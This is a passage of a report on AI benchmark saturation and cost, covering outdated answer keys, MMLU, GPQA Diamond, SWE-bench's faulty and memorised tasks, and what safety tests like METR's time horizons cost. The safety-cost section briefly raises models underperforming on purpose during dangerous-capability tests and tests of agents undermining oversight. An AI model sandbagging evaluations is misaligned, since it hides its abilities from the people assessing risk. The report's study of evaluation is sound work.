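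Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to help find or extract the current answers, then tested the same two models against those answers. They single out these two for losing relatively many marks for current answers, and suggest that newer models are more exposed to outdated keys. Alternatively, the two models may tend to agree with answers they helped to produce. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini's rate of such losses (24.06%) almost equals the share of questions with an outdated key (24.19%). Taken literally, this means it gave the current answer to nearly every one of those questions, which is hard to believe of a small model released a year before the facts were checked.

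BoolQ's figure of 63.8% needs a different caution because each of its yes-or-no questions comes with a passage. Adding the passage shifted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers away from the current facts and towards the old answer key. Jiang and colleagues see this as further harm from outdated material. But in a reading comprehension test, a model should follow the passage it is given, so an old key can still be correct for that purpose. The problem is using the same questions to test current knowledge.

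A test's age doesn't predict these percentages well either. BoolQ and Natural Questions both date from 2019, yet they have the highest and lowest shares of outdated answer keys. TriviaQA, from 2017, and TruthfulQA, from 2022, have almost the same share. The kind of question seems to matter more than the year of release.

#### Why nobody updates the answers

Cost alone is unlikely to stop maintainers from updating these tests. When a reviewer asked whether the fact-finding method was practical, Jiang and colleagues calculated that running it on the 798 time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions had cost $49.53, or about six cents a question. People would still have to check the results, since roughly a tenth of the answers would be wrong, but updating the test would take much less work than building a new one.

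The comparability argument also applies to updating a single answer key. Researchers couldn't compare scores on the new key directly with scores on the old one unless they also had the earlier models' answers to mark again. This could discourage maintainers even when the corrections are cheap. Reviewers criticised Jiang and colleagues for diagnosing a well-known problem without proposing a remedy, and the team replied that a short paper could reasonably stop at diagnosis. Because the study stopped there, it offers no evidence on whether researchers would adopt a corrected version.

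Natural Questions and TruthfulQA each gained more than 1,000 citations in 2024, and citations of the five old tests have generally been rising. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign of growing use. However, a paper may cite a benchmark as background without running it, and the number of papers about language models has also grown. The share of new evaluations that use TruthfulQA could therefore be falling while its citations rise. To test the prediction that old benchmarks last longer in peer-reviewed papers than in companies' announcements, researchers would have to measure what share of each year's evaluations report scores on the old benchmarks.

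### Who uses a benchmark after its authors

The NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track is one of the most prominent places to publish a new benchmark. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the benchmarks it accepted were later used by anyone except their authors. Such a count would show how often adoption follows acceptance, which is the main form of approval that the research community gives a benchmark.

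*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), a study of safety benchmarks for language models, notes that no central record tracks which benchmarks people run. It therefore counts citations, excluding self-citations, and stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. Both measure attention more directly than use, because a company that runs a benchmark internally may leave neither a citation nor a star.

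A better study would search later papers for scores on all the benchmarks that the track accepted in one year. It would exclude papers that share an author with the paper that introduced the benchmark, and follow every benchmark for the same length of time, perhaps two years. The search would need to cover the full text, because abstracts rarely list every benchmark a paper uses.

Researchers have made counts closer to this in two specialised fields. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) examined 204 papers about data on how people learn. These papers used 172 datasets, of which 132 (76.7%) appeared in only one paper, 20 in two, and 20 in three or more. Only 56 of the 172 were original to the papers in the sample, so at least 76 of the datasets that appeared once came from elsewhere. The count therefore shows that most datasets had few users in this field, but not how many were used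 only by their authors.

The second field covers models trained on satellite images and other geographical data. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found 401 benchmarks in 152 papers. The three most popular accounted for only 10.6% of all evaluations, and most of the others appeared in one or two papers. The number that appeared in a single paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Some of that rise is expected, because the newest benchmarks had the least time to be used in a second paper. But the paper also found that evaluations have not become more concentrated on a shared set of tests since 2023.

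Most benchmarks had few users, both in the geographical field and in the older language and vision research that Ott and colleagues studied. In language and vision, however, a small group of datasets attracted a large share of the work, which let researchers compare their models. Researchers in the geographical field aren't stuck on one outdated test, but they use so many tests that they can't say which model is best. Leaving an old benchmark therefore solves only part of the problem if its users move to different replacements.

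Ott and colleagues also found that the 20 popular datasets in their comparison more often combined several smaller benchmarks, typically two and in one case eight, while each of the 20 neglected datasets had just one. They had expected this because a bundle covers more abilities and should take longer to saturate. Bundles could also be more popular because better-resourced teams build them and are better at publicising them. With only 40 datasets from the two extremes, the comparison can't separate these explanations.

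Even an award doesn't ensure later use. The learning analytics review identified three datasets that had won a prize from the Educational Data Mining conference. Two appeared in six papers each, but the third appeared in only one.

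## The histories of MMLU, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench

Most datasets attract few users, but MMLU, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified each became a standard test for frontier models. Researchers have studied all three closely enough to roughly date the main events in their histories, including when each stopped distinguishing between the best models.

### MMLU

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) because models had matched people on GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE, within about a year of each test's release. Students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while the three smaller versions scored about 25%, the result expected from guessing among four options. Hendrycks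 and colleagues expected the test to be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

They also estimated that experts would score 89.8%. For some subjects they used real exam results, such as the 95th-percentile score of about 87% on the medical licensing exam. For the rest, they made an educated guess. Google's claim that Gemini had outperformed human experts was therefore based on a lead of 0.2 points over a partly guessed figure.

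Other researchers were using MMLU by May 2022, when *UL2* reported a score of 39.2% for a new language model and compared it with three others. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, and then scores almost stopped rising. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that most frontier models from the first half of 2024 scored between 86% and 87%. GPT-4o scored 87.4%, only one point above GPT-4 Turbo, although it had improved by more than 10% on the mathematics benchmark MATH. Rewording the prompt could change an MMLU score by 4 or 5 points, so a one-point lead meant little. By mid-2024, and perhaps a year earlier, MMLU had lost most of its ability to distinguish between frontier models.

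The answer key was also unreliable. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error, based on 14 experts' checks of 100 questions from each subject. In virology, 57% of the checked questions did. Some college chemistry questions had been copied so badly that part of the question appeared as option A and the real option D was missing. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.

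These errors explain only part of the plateau. A model that got every sound question right and every faulty one wrong would score about 93.5%, so the best models of 2024 were still losing six or seven points for other reasons. Gema and colleagues also report that the errors changed the rankings. When they left out the faulty virology questions, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to joint first among the ten models they ranked again. They give its original rank as 16th, but that comes from a longer list of models. Only 43 virology questions remained, and the four models tied for first each answered just one more correctly than the three tied for fifth.

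More worryingly, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones in professional law and formal logic. A model that worked out the right answer should usually be marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the questions during training.

Two replacements appeared in June 2024. MMLU-Redux consists of the 5,700 questions that Gema and colleagues checked, with the faults labelled. It helps with errors but not with saturation, since leaving out faulty questions tends to push the top scores closer to 100%. MMLU-Pro was meant to fix both problems. Wang and colleagues dropped 5,886 questions that more than four of eight small models answered correctly, and added harder ones from other sources. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, so that most questions had ten options, and experts removed any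 new ones that they found to be correct. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro and GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.7%, a gap of 9 points, compared with 1 point on MMLU.

Many developers adopted MMLU-Pro. The technical reports from 2025 and early 2026 described earlier give scores on MMLU-Pro for more than twice as many models as on MMLU. Some academic researchers have also moved to harder tests. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes MMLU as too easy for the best models and builds a harder variant of MMLU-Pro by adding more wrong options. OpenAI gives no MMLU score in its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Developers of open and weaker models, such as Sarvam AI, have kept reporting MMLU scores the longest.

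### GPQA Diamond

GPQA, from 2023, has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed to be hard to answer with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts did poorly even after spending an average of more than 30 minutes with web access. GPQA Diamond contains only the questions on which expert checkers supported the answer key and most non-experts were wrong.

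The usual figure of 65% for expert accuracy comes from the larger GPQA set. LabIndex, a site that collects information about benchmarks, gives 81.3% for experts on Diamond itself. The difference matters if a test counts as saturated once models outperform people. In Vals AI's runs, o1 scored 73%, which is above the first figure but below the second, and o3 scored 84%, which is above both. The 81.3% figure probably overstates how well other experts would do, because these experts' answers helped determine which questions went into Diamond.

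Epoch AI chose GPQA Diamond as one of the two tests for the first release of its benchmarking hub, and by 2025 it was the test that developers of closed models reported most often. The best scores then converged. The AI tool directory There's An AI For That lists six scores that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported for their own models between December 2025 and April 2026. All six are between 93.2% and 94.4%, a difference of fewer than three questions. In May 2026 Epoch AI called the test saturated, but also said it had "remarkable staying power".

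In Vals AI's archived table, the top 17 models are within about three points, or six questions, of each other. One of them, MiniMax-M3, scored 92.7%, while Claude Fable 5.1, which costs about 40 times as much per output token, scored 93.4%. A customer could learn almost nothing from these scores about whether the more expensive model was worth the money.

Errors in the test may explain some of the missing points. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. A model that answered every valid question correctly and guessed on the rest would average 94%, which is about where the scores converged. But GPT-6 Astra scored 96%. Either fewer questions are invalid than estimated, or the model's answers match faulty keys more often than guesses would.

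Harder tests were available well before the scores converged. Humanity's Last Exam appeared in January 2025, and *SuperGPQA* (2025), which covers 285 graduate disciplines, followed in February. Developers added Humanity's Last Exam to their tables without removing GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement includes both. Six models score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, and Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.7 of a point, or less than two questions. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Astra is almost eight points behind Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI also still reports ARC-AGI-1, on which all five models with reported scores get 97.5% or 98.5%.

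A new test in the same format as GPQA might not last long. Epoch AI argues that reasoning tests no longer work if their tasks are text-only, can be done by experts within hours, and have answers that are easy to grade. It recommends giving up at least one of these features, but warns that this takes more time and money. In one informal trial, its staff labelled the parts of an IKEA product and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models scored about 40%.

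Rerunning GPQA Diamond is cheap. According to Vals AI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol used about 4,840 tokens per question. At $20 per million output tokens, one run through all 198 questions would cost roughly $19.

Academic use also continued after the top models' scores had converged. "Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection" appeared in the same month as Epoch AI's verdict and called the test a "meaningful discriminator" for the best systems. This was out of date as a claim about ranking those systems, but the paper uses the questions to study whether a model's written reasoning can predict if its answer is correct. That requires a mix of right and wrong answers, which weaker models still give.

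Even Epoch AI apparently still uses GPQA Diamond. According to LLM Reference's *GPQA*, Epoch ran the questions on Google's new Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, five months after calling the benchmark saturated. It may have wanted another shared test to compare new models with old ones. Because Epoch ran the test rather than Google, the result doesn't show whether Google still uses the benchmark to advertise its models.

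### SWE-bench and its Verified subset

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues designed *SWE-bench* (2023) as a coding test closer to real work than the short problems in HumanEval. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it.

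A model receives the issue description and the project's code, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests. The grading software then runs the tests that the original fix made pass, along with older tests that check whether the rest of the program still works. The model gets credit only if all of them pass. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Jimenez and colleagues also offered SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks that is cheaper to run, to encourage adoption. By August 2024 the best agents had reached 20% on the full benchmark and 43% on Lite.

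OpenAI used SWE-bench to help track how well its models could work autonomously, and was concerned that faulty tasks made them look less capable than they were. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each. OpenAI excluded any task to which at least one reviewer had a serious objection, which removed 68.3% of them. OpenAI and the original SWE-bench team published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified on 13 August 2024. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on this subset, compared with 16% on the full test. The subset had fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so removing faulty tasks probably caused part of the increase.

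Adoption was fast. By December, *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) was running all its issue-resolving experiments on Verified.

Verified didn't solve the problem of contamination. Jimenez and colleagues had pointed out that the benchmark could be updated with issues newer than models' training data, but Verified was a fixed selection from the 2023 tasks. OpenAI warned at its launch that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of those tasks.

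#### How a test can reject a correct fix

One task in SWE-bench Verified concerns Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. According to the issue, Pyreverse ignores type hints, the labels programmers use to state what kind of value a variable should hold. If a programmer marks the variable `a` as text, the diagram should show "a : String".

A model could solve this by adding a function called `read_type_hint`, or by changing existing code without adding a function, and either approach could produce exactly the diagram requested. But the developer who wrote the original fix named a new function `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function before it checks any diagrams. The name doesn't appear in the issue. If the model hasn't used it, the import fails and the model gets no credit, even if its code fully resolves the issue.

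Other tests require work that the task doesn't describe. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes only one problem, but its tests cover three, because the original change fixed all three.

#### OpenAI's first audit

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months when OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in about 82 tasks (59.4%).

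The 138 tasks were those most likely to have faults, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, the 82 faulty ones would be 16.4% of the total. That is well above the 5–10% error rate Epoch AI had previously estimated, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. In one case, a test required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to the parameter's introduction in a later version of the software.

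Contamination and faulty tests can combine to make a task reward memory more than programming skill. If a test requires an arbitrary name, a programmer who has never seen the original fix is unlikely to guess it, but a model that has memorized the fix can supply it.

To see how widespread contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so these examples show that contamination exists but not how much it raised any model's score.

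OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, until OpenAI had new tests of its own.

#### The replacement fails too

OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted about five months. In eight months, frontier models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on Pro's 731 public tasks, about as high as the best score on Verified when OpenAI abandoned that test. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a second audit. Software first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher then did a closer review and judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, while human engineers identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, withdrew its recommendation and didn't name another test to replace Pro.

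Models can pass some broken tasks. If they could pass none of the 200 broken tasks, the highest possible score would be 72.6%, but models had already scored higher. Some tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, but the agent review put only 4.1% of the benchmark in that category. Models must therefore also have passed some tasks with unfair tests or unclear instructions, by guessing the hidden requirements or remembering them. OpenAI's February check had found some contamination in Pro, though less than in Verified.

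Other organisations had already put work into Pro. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, adopted it for its public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how its staff reproduced OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.4 and fixed problems in the testing software. CAIS's experience shows the risk of switching early, since a new benchmark can lose credibility soon after an evaluator has set it up.

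#### Verified after February 2026

OpenAI followed its own advice when it announced GPT-6 Astra. It reported coding results on tests such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE and FrontierCode, but none on SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Pro.

The clearest evidence that Verified is still used comes from evaluators and the benchmark's maintainers. On 12 February, 11 days before OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI overhauled its software for running Verified, and it made further changes on 6 March. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still publishes the results. In May, the SWE-bench website still had a leaderboard for Verified, along with news of ProgramBench, a new test in which models write whole programs from scratch.

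It is less clear whether rival developers stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The counts described earlier can't show a change after February, so finding out would require comparing the release announcements of Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers one by one.

Even before the audit, scores on Verified weren't fully comparable. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because some tasks wouldn't run reliably on their systems. Later Anthropic releases used all 500. The effect may be small, since leaving out the 16 tasks that Epoch AI excludes would change GPT-5 Mini's score by 0.1 points.

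### Comparing the three

| | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2020 | 2023 | August 2024 |
| Early score | GPT-3, 43.9% | GPT-4, 39% | GPT-4o, 33.2% |
| Top scores close together or rising slowly | March 2023 to mid-2024 | By early 2026 | By February 2026 |
| Who called for a change | The makers of MMLU-Pro, June 2024 | Epoch AI, May 2026 | OpenAI, February 2026 |
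| Replacement at that time | MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA | SWE-bench Pro, later found faulty |
| Evidence of later use | Indian models, survey of August 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026; Epoch AI, October 2026 | SWE-bench leaderboard, May 2026 |

MMLU's history fits the narrower incentive argument fairly well, since the leading companies mostly stopped reporting scores on the test while developers of weaker models continued. It also fits the argument that an old test remains useful for weaker models. Comparability helps explain why the leading companies kept reporting MMLU until 2024, since each could still compare its score with the others'. A shortage of replacements can't explain the test's continued use after June 2024, because MMLU-Pro was available and separated the leading models much better.

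The incentive argument doesn't explain the use of GPQA Diamond well. Astra's lead of less than two questions is hardly worth advertising, and the same announcement includes a harder test on which Astra is behind. Habit and the low cost of rerunning the test are more plausible reasons for keeping the row in the table. Comparability may matter too, because readers can find a GPQA Diamond score for almost any recent model. The old test has stayed in use alongside newer ones, as one would expect if labs kept it out of habit.

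SWE-bench Verified best shows how hard it is to build a good replacement. OpenAI dropped the old benchmark for one it thought was better, then found that the new one had many of the same faults. Both benchmarks reuse tests that programmers wrote to check one particular change, and such tests often reject other valid solutions. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for evaluating models, which would avoid this problem but require more work.

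OpenAI's behaviour also counts against the claim that benchmark makers protect their own work. The company helped create SWE-bench Verified and used it to track risks from its models, yet published the audit that discredited the benchmark. It may also have had a commercial reason to do so, since it is hard to promote a new model with a test on which scores have almost stopped rising. Epoch AI's continued maintenance of the benchmark better fits the argument that old benchmarks stay in use out of habit, although keeping old results available also helps researchers study long-term trends.

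The histories of three famous benchmarks aren't enough to establish how common these patterns are. They are well documented partly because people used the benchmarks for so long, and a test that developers dropped as soon as it saturated would have been less likely to be audited. The possible causes also overlap. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, progress had slowed, the company knew about the faults and a replacement seemed ready, so it's unclear from this case which mattered most. Better evidence would come from pairs of similar benchmarks that saturated at about the same time, where only one had a usable replacement or only one had been publicly audited.

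## What safety benchmarks cost to build and run

Some safety benchmarks are fairly cheap. One well-known set of questions about hazardous knowledge cost less per question than Humanity's Last Exam paid per question in prizes. Tests cost more when they have to show that a model could carry out a dangerous task from start to finish. Their developers have to design realistic tasks that take days, pay experts to attempt them, and get access to a model without its usual restrictions. Money is the main obstacle for a few of these tests, but for others, skilled people or access to models seems harder to get.

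### From a threat to a finished test

Building a dangerous-capability test starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm and which steps they would need help with. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, required one in a request for proposals with an initial deadline of April 2025. It wanted tests of whether AI agents could automate AI research, undermine human oversight or carry out cyberattacks, among other things. It preferred tasks that would be real bottlenecks for an attacker over tests of general skill. MMLU did not need a threat model, and its questions could be collected from existing exams.

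The threat model also affects how hard the tasks have to be. Open Philanthropy asked for tests that can "rule in" a risk, where a high score would be compelling evidence that the model could cause serious harm. Easier tasks can help rule a risk out, because a model that fails them probably can't do the real ones. Cybench, a set of computer security puzzles, includes tasks that take people days, but Open Philanthropy still counts it as a test of a precursor ability because it doesn't directly check whether a model can discover the most valuable kinds of unknown software flaw.

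Harder tasks need better experts, as FrontierMath did, but a safety test may also need expensive material. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp describes a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. Canal says doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone had written a task. A flaw could also go out of date suddenly, because it is no longer secret once the software's maker finds and repairs it.

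Next comes a review for hazardous content, which most ordinary benchmarks don't need. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, handled this by asking about knowledge close to the dangerous material, but not the dangerous material itself, and by removing sensitive questions before publication. Their 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity cost over $200,000 to develop, or about $55 each. Humanity's Last Exam had a prize fund of $500,000, or $200 for each of its final 2,500 questions, not counting its organisers' and reviewers' work.

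The comparison is rough, since many contributors to Humanity's Last Exam won no prize and took part out of interest or for authorship credit. Still, it is some evidence that a benchmark isn't expensive simply because it concerns safety. The makers of a weapons-related test can't easily hold an open contest, though, because they would be inviting strangers to write down dangerous knowledge and send it in.

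Human baselines add to the cost of safety tests, as they do for GPQA and many other ordinary tests. Safety tests may need two baselines, one for professionals and one for novices. Open Philanthropy was often interested in both, because a model could pose a threat by making experts faster or by letting beginners do an expert's work.

A tester also has to check that the model performed as well as it could. This involves choosing suitable software to run the model, fixing failures unrelated to ability, and making sure the model didn't run out of tokens. Coding benchmarks need the same work, but a developer who wants to advertise a coding score has good reason to do it well. The developer has less reason to do so on a test of dangerous capabilities, where a low score is convenient. An outside tester who gets a low score has to find out whether the model lacked the ability, had a poor set-up,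 refused the task or underperformed on purpose.

Refusals alone can change a benchmark's ranking of models. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, reports results from GDPx, a test of long professional tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis announced in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. According to SemiAnalysis, safety filters lowered both scores, and leaving out cybersecurity, biology and alignment moves Astra into first place. To measure what these models could do without filters, evaluators have to ask the developers for a different version.

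Finally, someone has to store the tasks securely. Makers of ordinary benchmarks often do this to prevent contamination, but a leak from a safety benchmark could also help an attacker, for example by revealing a software flaw. Running private tasks takes some care too. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, will run its private tasks on an open model only through a provider that keeps no data.

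### METR's long tasks

METR's best-known measure shows how much one of these steps can hold up a test. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks meant to capture skills used in research or software engineering. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve can be written as

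P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Errors in the human times carry straight over into the result. If every time in the suite were twice the true one, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be.

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gets most of its human completion times by hiring professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of 4 and 16 hours would give a time of √(4 × 16) = 8 hours. The average leaves out failed attempts, even though people spent time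 on them too.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger suite because the best models were solving most of the old one.

| | March 2025 suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, in minutes | 289 (interval 110 to 1,268) | 320 (interval 170 to 729) |

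METR more than doubled the number of long tasks, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five. The times for the other 26 are estimates. Adding long tasks made the measurements more precise, as the narrower interval for Claude Opus 4.5 indicates. But this interval comes from resampling the tasks and runs, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the estimated times are too high or too low as a group.

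METR pays at least $50 an hour for human baselines, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs to spend weeks on a test.

By then the suite was too easy. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Overlap between tasks adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) explained in March that the suite's roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar ones, and that a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. Since May, METR's results page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

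On 20 November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with a newer suite of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the originals. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Such a task may need expert time for every model tested, whereas once METR has measured how long a task takes people, it can reuse that measurement for years.

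METR had announced in January that harder tests were a priority, so the public waited almost ten months for them. Newsroom America reports that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, it would have grown about fivefold during the wait. Ten months is only a rough guide to the build time, because METR may have started before January and probably didn't spend the whole period on this one project. But in that time, a suite designed around January's best models could become too easy before it was released.

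### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A randomised trial of novices tests a threat model more directly than a set of questions, but takes longer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models or only ordinary internet resources. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance, and the investigators didn't know who was in which group.

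Of the people with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. These were about four and five people, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. Results on the individual tasks are more informative. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean models reduced success, to 2.62.

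The paper came out in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended, and developers had by then replaced the models used in the trial. On METR's suite, o3, one of the strongest models when the trial began, has a time horizon of about two hours, while Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, has one of about 12 hours. METR's tasks involve software, so this sixfold increase needn't mean that newer models would help novices more in a laboratory. But it is a good reason not to treat the trial's result as evidence about current models.

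The same laboratory tasks would still be informative with new models, since so few people finished them that there is plenty of room for improvement. Repeating the trial would mean recruiting another group of novices and supervising them in a laboratory for weeks, whereas a developer can rerun multiple-choice questions on a new model within a day.

### What a run costs

Building a benchmark is mostly a one-off expense, but running it costs money for every model tested. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects cost figures for tests in which a model works as an agent. One of its main examples is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs agents under shared conditions and spent about $40,000 on 21,730 single-task runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. That averages $1.84 per run and about $490 for one model on one benchmark, but the costs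 vary enormously.

| Benchmark | One evaluation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 programming issues | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Questions that require web research and tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Seven AI research tasks of up to eight hours | $140 to $840 for computing |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replication of 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

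Running GPQA Diamond with GPT-5.6 Sol would cost roughly $19, while the most expensive GAIA evaluation cost about 150 times as much. Spending more didn't always produce a better score. One agent scored 28.5% on GAIA for $2,828, and another scored 57.6% for $1,686. In November 2026, running GDPx cost an average of $51.41 per task with Claude Opus 5.5 and $16.29 with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored only 1.1 points lower.

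METR's RE-Bench, which tests whether models can do AI research, also allows a rough comparison between the costs of building and running a benchmark. Its human baseline consists of 71 attempts by experts. If every attempt took the full eight hours, the baseline would have cost $28,400 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. That is 34 times the highest computing cost in the table for a single pass. A tester would have to pay the experts first, but would eventually spend more on computing after running enough models enough times.

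All these figures are for single runs, which aren't very reliable. On τ-bench, a customer service test, an agent that succeeds in 60% of single runs may succeed in eight runs out of eight only 25% of the time. Repeating every Holistic Agent Leaderboard evaluation eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. The project has paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability, so its results are getting older, even though people use the leaderboard to compare the latest models. A shortage of money can therefore force a choice between current results and reliable ones.

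#### Why question sets are easier to shorten

Testers can often remove most of a benchmark's questions and still rank models in nearly the same order. HELM, a large collection of language tests, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models in 2022, but researchers later found that it could have used 100 to 200 times less computing. Another team reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. This works because most questions do little to distinguish better models from worse ones. Removing a question that every model gets right, or that every model gets wrong, doesn't change the ranking.

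For agent tests, the best comparable method reduces testing by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, partly because there are fewer tasks to remove. It keeps the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved. CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of 45 papers, would have less than half a task left after a hundredfold cut. The remaining tasks are also long, and their results vary from run to run, so a tester who removes tasks may have to repeat the others more often and lose some of the saving.

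Shortening a test is even riskier when the test checks whether a model is dangerous. A small sample of tasks can rank ten models in the same order as the full test but miss the one task on which a model does something alarming. Open Philanthropy wants benchmarks to include the hardest tasks an attacker would need to complete, but keeping only medium-difficulty tasks would remove these.

#### Falling prices

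Cottier (2025), a researcher at Epoch AI, estimates in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that the price of a given level of ability falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. An evaluation that costs $40,000 today would cost about $4,400 after a year at the slowest rate and about $44 at the fastest.

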